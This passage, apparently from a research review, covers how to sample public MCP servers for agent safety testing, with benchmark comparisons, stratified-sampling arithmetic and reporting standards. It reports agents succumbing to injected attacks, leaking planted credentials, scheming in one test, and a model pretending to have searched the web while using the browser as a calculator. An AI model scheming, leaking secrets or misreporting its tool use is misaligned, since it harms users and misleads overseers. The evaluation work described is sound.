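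The example is real, but it doesn't show that public servers are a good way to predict products. Calendars are an obvious thing to connect to an assistant, so a forecaster could have expected the product without looking at GitHub. With 19,388 servers in Stein's dataset, almost any new connector is likely to have had a similar public server before it. How often a public server leads to a product matters more, and most probably never do.

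Researchers could test this by taking all the servers published in one month and counting how many had an equivalent in a major chat product a year later. If servers with many early downloads were much more likely to have one, downloads would be a useful warning sign. The test would work best for connectors to well-known services, because a company's payroll server may never have a public version.

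Early signs will also become harder to read if agents rely more on general-purpose tools. An agent with a browser can manage appointments on Google Calendar's website, so the use of agents for scheduling could grow without any new calendar server. For general-purpose tools, Stein suggests monitoring published agent skills instead, because their written instructions are more specific to a task. Stein adds that tracking public tools will stop being useful if agents build their own tools as they need them.

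## Using public servers to test agent safety

Most benchmark builders favor servers that start every time, need no paid account and return results a program can check, because automated tests run most smoothly with them. This selection makes sense for measuring how well agents use tools, but it excludes many of the servers that could do the most harm.

### The tools in existing tests

For *MCPVerse* (2025), Lei, Yang and colleagues chose 65 servers with 552 tools from Smithery, MCP.so and ModelScope. They favored stable servers from established organizations or with many users, and kept only a few that need a key. They wrote no tasks for servers whose results are hard to check automatically, such as Gmail and Notion, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent asked to send an email would send it to the wrong person. Those servers' tools may still appear as distractors, which are tools that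 a task doesn't require.

In *LiveMCPBench*, Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025) filtered more strictly. They started with 5,588 server configurations from MCP.so, removed every server that needs a key and then rejected poor ones by hand, which left 70 servers (1.3%) with 527 tools. Excluding servers that need keys, as Liu and colleagues also did for MCPEvol-Bench, removes most servers that act on someone's account.

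The 36 servers in *MCP-Atlas* include Slack, Notion and Google Workspace, along with several that run commands or code. The benchmark scores only the agent's final answer, by counting how many of the expected facts it contains, so an agent that deleted a file along the way could still pass. The paper warns against treating a good score as proof that an agent is safe for high-stakes work. It also describes the servers as a representative sample of the MCP ecosystem, although they were selected for stability, documentation and variety.

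Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Bench*, likewise call their 28 servers representative, but their account of collecting the servers doesn't explain how they chose them. Only three are for software development, fewer than for media and entertainment, whereas about two-thirds of the published servers in Stein's data mainly support software and IT work. The two sets of categories differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

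Two other benchmarks measure safety directly. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has 245 cases, each an ordinary task with one attack added. The tasks come from five areas of MCP-Universe, the benchmark that Hasan and colleagues used to test tool descriptions. Separate automatic checks recorded whether each of 13 models completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. In the December 2025 results, attacks succeeded in 29.8% to 48.2% of cases, depending on the model. Newer models may do better or worse, and because every case contained an attack, the figures can't show how often agents in use are compromised.

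*MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, first posted in April 2026) tests whether agents leak credentials when there is no attacker. The researchers connected agents to eight trusted servers, including ones for files, databases, web browsing and shell commands, and planted fake passwords and keys in the data. They then assigned 147 office and programming tasks, such as writing a report or a deployment script, and searched the agents' tool calls for the planted text. The main result excludes tasks that told the agent to copy everything. In the remaining risky tasks, the five models copied a credential to a place where it didn't belong in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs. The text search misses credentials that an agent has encoded or paraphrased, so the true rates may be higher.

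| Test | Size | How the builders chose | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPVerse | 65 servers, 552 tools | Stable servers from three platforms | Most servers that need keys; tasks for Gmail and Notion |
| LiveMCPBench | 70 servers, 527 tools | Servers from MCP.so, checked by hand | Servers that need keys; poor-quality servers |
| MCPEvol-Bench | 123 servers, 1,272 tools | Servers from nine categories that the researchers could run | Servers that need keys |
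| MCP-Atlas | 36 servers, 220 tools | Stable, well-documented servers with several related tools | Unstable or poorly documented servers |
| MCP-Bench | 28 servers, 250 tools | Not explained | Not explained |
| MCP-SafetyBench | 245 cases | Tasks from MCP-Universe, each with one attack added | One of MCP-Universe's six areas |
| MCPHunt | 8 servers, 147 tasks | Common kinds of servers | Email, cloud storage and automated software deployment |

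None of these is a random sample from a registry. The choice of tools can greatly affect a safety result. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 tests. In one that measures scheming (pursuing hidden goals by deception), the scheming rate fell from 59% to 3% when the test's designers removed a single tool. In 26 of the 40 tests, agents have only a narrow set of tools, which makes it hard to distinguish a safe agent from one that lacks the means to do harm.

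Li, Fung and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the tests and compared the safety rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. W was 0.10, so a model that looked safe on one test often looked unsafe on another. Some disagreement is expected because the tests cover different risks. For example, a model can resist malicious instructions in a web page and still break rules to meet a sales target.

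### Repeated tools in benchmark collections

Some benchmarks avoid running servers by using synthetic tools, which people or language models write for the test. Afsar compared the 2,766 tools from the random registry draw with two such collections, version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and the English part of UltraTool.

Afsar first counted exact repeats, meaning records with the same tool name and description as an earlier one. After removing them, Afsar looked for near-duplicates by comparing the words and word pairs in the remaining entries, giving rare words more weight. The similarity score runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same wording). A tool counted as a near-duplicate if it scored at least 0.70 against any other tool in its collection.

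| Collection | Records | Exact repeats | Distinct tools | Near-duplicates among distinct tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real MCP tools | 2,766 | 0.4% | 2,756 | 2.8% |
| BFCL | 8,726 | 68.8% | 2,724 | 16.7% |
| UltraTool | 14,084 | 85.6% | 2,032 | 0.3% |

The exact repeats occur mostly because the benchmark files list the available tools separately for each task, so a tool that serves fifty tasks appears fifty times. Reusing a tool is not a flaw in itself, since people also use the same tool for many jobs. But counting each record as a separate tool would make UltraTool appear to have seven times as many tools as it does, and shares calculated from the records would give the most reused tools the most weight.

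The near-duplicates in BFCL are more of a concern. Nearly all of them belong to different tasks, so two tasks that look independent may test an agent on almost the same tool. Among the real tools, every near-duplicate was on the same server as its match, where similar names such as `get_note` and `list_notes` are to be expected. This difference is partly due to the number of tools in each group. The real servers average 14.2 tools each, but BFCL averages only 1.8 distinct tools per task, so most pairs in BFCL have to come from different tasks.

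UltraTool is also synthetic, but it has fewer near-duplicates than the real servers, so Afsar attributes the repetition to BFCL rather than to synthetic collections in general. Very low similarity may also be unrealistic, since an agent with a real notes server has to choose between tools that sound much the same.

The comparison also covers only wording, so two tools that do the same job count as different if their descriptions differ. A synthetic tool with a unique description might return a success message every time, while a real tool with a copied description might time out or return a partial result. The duplication figures help estimate how many independent test cases a collection contains, but they don't measure how realistic its tools are.

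### Average risk, coverage and the worst case

Developers need different samples for safety tests depending on whether they want to find out how often an agent will cause harm in use, which kinds of tools it handles badly, or how much damage it could do.

The best argument for measuring average risk is that a decision to release an agent depends on how much harm to expect, which can only be estimated from a sample that resembles real use. Developers can also check the estimate after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, had the new model write the next reply and counted how often it misbehaved. They compared these forecasts with ones based on prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Among types of prohibited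 content whose rate changed by at least half, forecasts from the representative conversations correctly predicted a rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts from the difficult prompts.

OpenAI could do this because it has the logs. The equivalent for agents with tools would be a sample of real configurations and sessions, and public registries contain neither. A public substitute may be better than nothing. When Williams and colleagues replaced their own data with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They caution that this result is for chat and that agents with tools would need a separate check.

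Coverage means testing every kind of tool that exists, including those few people use. The best argument for it is that use changes quickly, and a sample based on current use leaves most tools almost untested. If testers drew npm servers in proportion to Stein's download counts, about four in five draws would come from the same 13 servers. A coverage test can reveal a weakness before the tool that triggers it becomes popular. Registries suit this aim because they list servers that hardly anyone has installed yet.

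A coverage test should produce a list of strengths and weaknesses, not one average. For MCPHunt, Li, Sun and colleagues wrote twelve risky tasks for each of nine routes that data can take, such as from a web page to a file. GPT-5.4 needlessly copied a credential in 0% of runs on some routes, but in 66.7% of runs on the route from the browser. The overall average would therefore be quite different for an agent that mostly browses the web and one that mostly edits files.

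Searching for the worst case makes sense when a single failure could be disastrous. Random sampling is a poor way to find such failures. Williams and colleagues describe a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Attackers also choose their targets deliberately, so testers should combine dangerous tools, broad permissions and missing approval steps, then use each result to plan the next attempt. One confirmed failure is enough to show that the agent can fail that way, but finding none is weak evidence of safety unless the search was thorough.

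MCP-SafetyBench is closest to this third aim, but its results are easy to mistake for average risk. Suppose attacks succeed against an agent 40% of the time, but only one session in 10,000 contains an attack. Attackers would then succeed in one session in 25,000, which is rare for a single user but would mean 40 successful attacks a day on a service with a million daily sessions. Zong and colleagues designed their mix of attacks to reflect realistic threats, but forecasting risk from their results would require data on how often each kind of attack happens.

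### Real servers or simulated ones

The best argument for simulated tools is that an agent with real ones could do harm during the test, such as by sending an email it shouldn't from a real account. Williams and colleagues make this point about unreleased models, which could leak data or damage live systems while researchers are trying to predict those failures.

Simulation also lets testers include tools that other benchmarks leave out. They can build an imitation bank or payroll system without a bank account or access to company records. They can start each agent in the same situation and make a tool fail at a chosen moment.

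Testing on real servers may expose agents to problems that a simulation's designers never thought of. The servers in *MCP-Atlas* return real rate limits, temporary errors and results split across several pages. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents in simulated environments, acknowledges that such environments can't fully reproduce ambiguous situations, unreliable tools or the tension between finishing a task and following safety rules.

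Li, Fung and colleagues found in their review that tests with more realistic environments tend to report more unsafe behavior. This might mean that simulations make agents look safer than they are, but the tests also differ in their tasks, models and definitions of failure. Running the same tasks with the same agent on real and simulated tools would isolate the effect of realism.

There is some evidence that simulated tools can be convincing. In a second experiment, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with coding agents. One language model simulated the tools' responses, and a second tried to pick the real continuation of a session from a pair containing one real and one simulated version. With a basic simulator, the second model wrongly picked the simulation only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the original session, a matching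 copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

This is a strong result for coding, but it may not hold for a test built from registry entries. The method depends on records of real sessions, which outside researchers rarely have. GPT-5.4 was also both the simulator and the judge, so it could have missed the same details when judging that it got wrong when simulating.

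In the ChatGPT forecasts, small differences between the test setup and the live product caused large errors. One behavior, using a browser tool as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web, was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as predicted. The researchers attribute most of this error to the test environment and suspect the main cause was a difference in how they generated replies, which they have since fixed.

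*MCP-Persona* (2026) describes a way to simulate private applications. The researchers explored how real tools behave and wrote programs that imitate them. They checked 14 imitation tools for the workplace app Lark against 50 recorded interactions, half of which had failed, after giving each imitation the same data that the real tool had at the time. They also built simulators from the documentation alone, but these returned generic error messages instead of Lark's specific ones. An agent may respond differently to "something went wrong" than to a message that names the missing permission, so testers should base simulations on observed behavior where they can.

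*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) combines live servers with recorded responses. Its pipeline creates tasks by letting an agent work with live servers, but any server that can write data has to run in a sandbox. The pipeline records the servers' responses and replays them during scoring, so every model faces the same conditions. About 12% of the tasks change something on a server. Test designers can declare certain effects off limits, such as deleting the wrong record, and an agent that causes one fails the task. A replay is most reliable when the agent makes calls like those in the recording, so it may be less suitable for finding unexpected behavior.

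For a payment server, it would make sense to start with a simulation and then use the provider's test mode, if it has one. Real payments should come last, with small sums and a person approving each one. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* recommends a similar progression for actions with serious consequences.

### A worked design

Suppose a developer can test an agent once on each of 200 public servers and is particularly worried about payments. About 8% of the servers in Stein's data have payment tools, so a random draw of 200 would include about 16 payment servers, though the number could easily be as low as 9 or as high as 24.

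The agent makes no harmful mistakes on the 16. If its true failure rate on payment servers is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Payment servers tested without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 60 | 5% |
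| 300 | 1% |

An agent could therefore pass the tests on all 16 servers and still mishandle one payment server in six. The developer can get a much better answer from the same 200 tests by drawing 60 payment servers and 140 others. This is called stratified sampling, which means dividing a list into groups and drawing at random from each.

Payment servers now make up 30% of the sample but still only 8% of the list, so a plain average would give them too much influence. The same kind of weights as in the download example correct for this. The failures here are invented:

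| Group | Share of the list | Servers tested | Weight | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 8% | 60 | 0.08 / 0.30 = 0.27 | 12 (20%) |
| Other | 92% | 140 | 0.92 / 0.70 = 1.31 | 7 (5%) |

The plain average is 19 failures in 200 tests, or 9.5%. The weights restore the average for the whole list:

(12 × 0.27 + 7 × 1.31) / 200 ≈ 6.2%

Including extra payment servers barely reduces overall precision. The standard error of the 6.2% is about 1.7 percentage points, close to that of a simple random sample of 200. If payment servers made up 2% of use, weighting the same results by use instead of listings would give 5.3%.

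Williams and colleagues suggest the same method for rare failures in chat. Researchers would oversample conversations in which misbehavior is likely and then correct for the oversampling.

The developer would have to rely on automatic labels to find the payment servers, and some of those labels would be wrong. The errors don't bias the overall average as long as the weights use the labels from the original draw, but they do weaken the result for payments. If only 45 of the 60 servers could move money, finding no failures on those 45 would rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

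Many of the drawn servers will not start or will require a login. The developer should replace them with other servers drawn at random, not with servers known to work. The result then applies only to servers that run without an account, which is a serious limitation for testing payment tools. The developer could simulate some of the missing servers, as long as it reports those results separately.

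Testing an agent 60 times with one payment server shows how consistently it behaves with that server, but can't replace testing it with 60 different servers. The agent might fail with a server that has a vague description or an unusual confirmation step. Testing with near-copies of the same server has this limitation to a lesser degree.

The developer also has to decide which other tools the agent will have during each test. Liu and colleagues drew two to five servers at random from the same category for each task. That produces plausible sets for some jobs, but it never pairs a notes server with a ticket server if they are in different categories. A better method would add each drawn server, along with the host's built-in tools, to several configurations that people have published.

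### What a test report should disclose

Readers need to know exactly which tools an agent had, because changing the tools can change the result. In a July 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues used language models to alter servers in ways developers commonly do, such as adding tools and changing arguments. GPT-5.4's task performance dropped by 13.7% on the altered servers. They measured ordinary tasks, but there is no reason to expect safety results to be more stable.

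Li, Fung and colleagues propose minimum reporting standards for agent safety tests. For a test that uses public servers, the report should include at least:

- the aim of the test, and the agents or servers to which the result should apply
- the registry or directory, the date of the copy and how many servers each filter removed
- how the testers drew the sample, with the random seed and each group's chance of selection
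- what happened with every server in the draw, including those that failed to start or required a login
- the version of each local server and a saved tool list for each remote one
- whether the testers changed any descriptions or safety annotations
- the model, host, other tools, permissions and approval settings
- which tools were real, sandboxed or simulated, and how the testers checked the simulations
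- how the testers decided what counted as a failure, and how often a second check disagreed
- the number of tests and failures in each group, the weights and the margin of error

Afsar provides a good model for the sampling items. Afsar published the seed, all 400 outcomes, and a digital fingerprint of the exact list used for the draw, so anyone who repeats the draw can check whether they have the same list.

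A careful summary of the invented payment test might read, "The agent failed on 12 of 60 payment servers and 7 of 140 others. Among listed servers that run without an account, the weighted failure rate was 6.2%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 10%."
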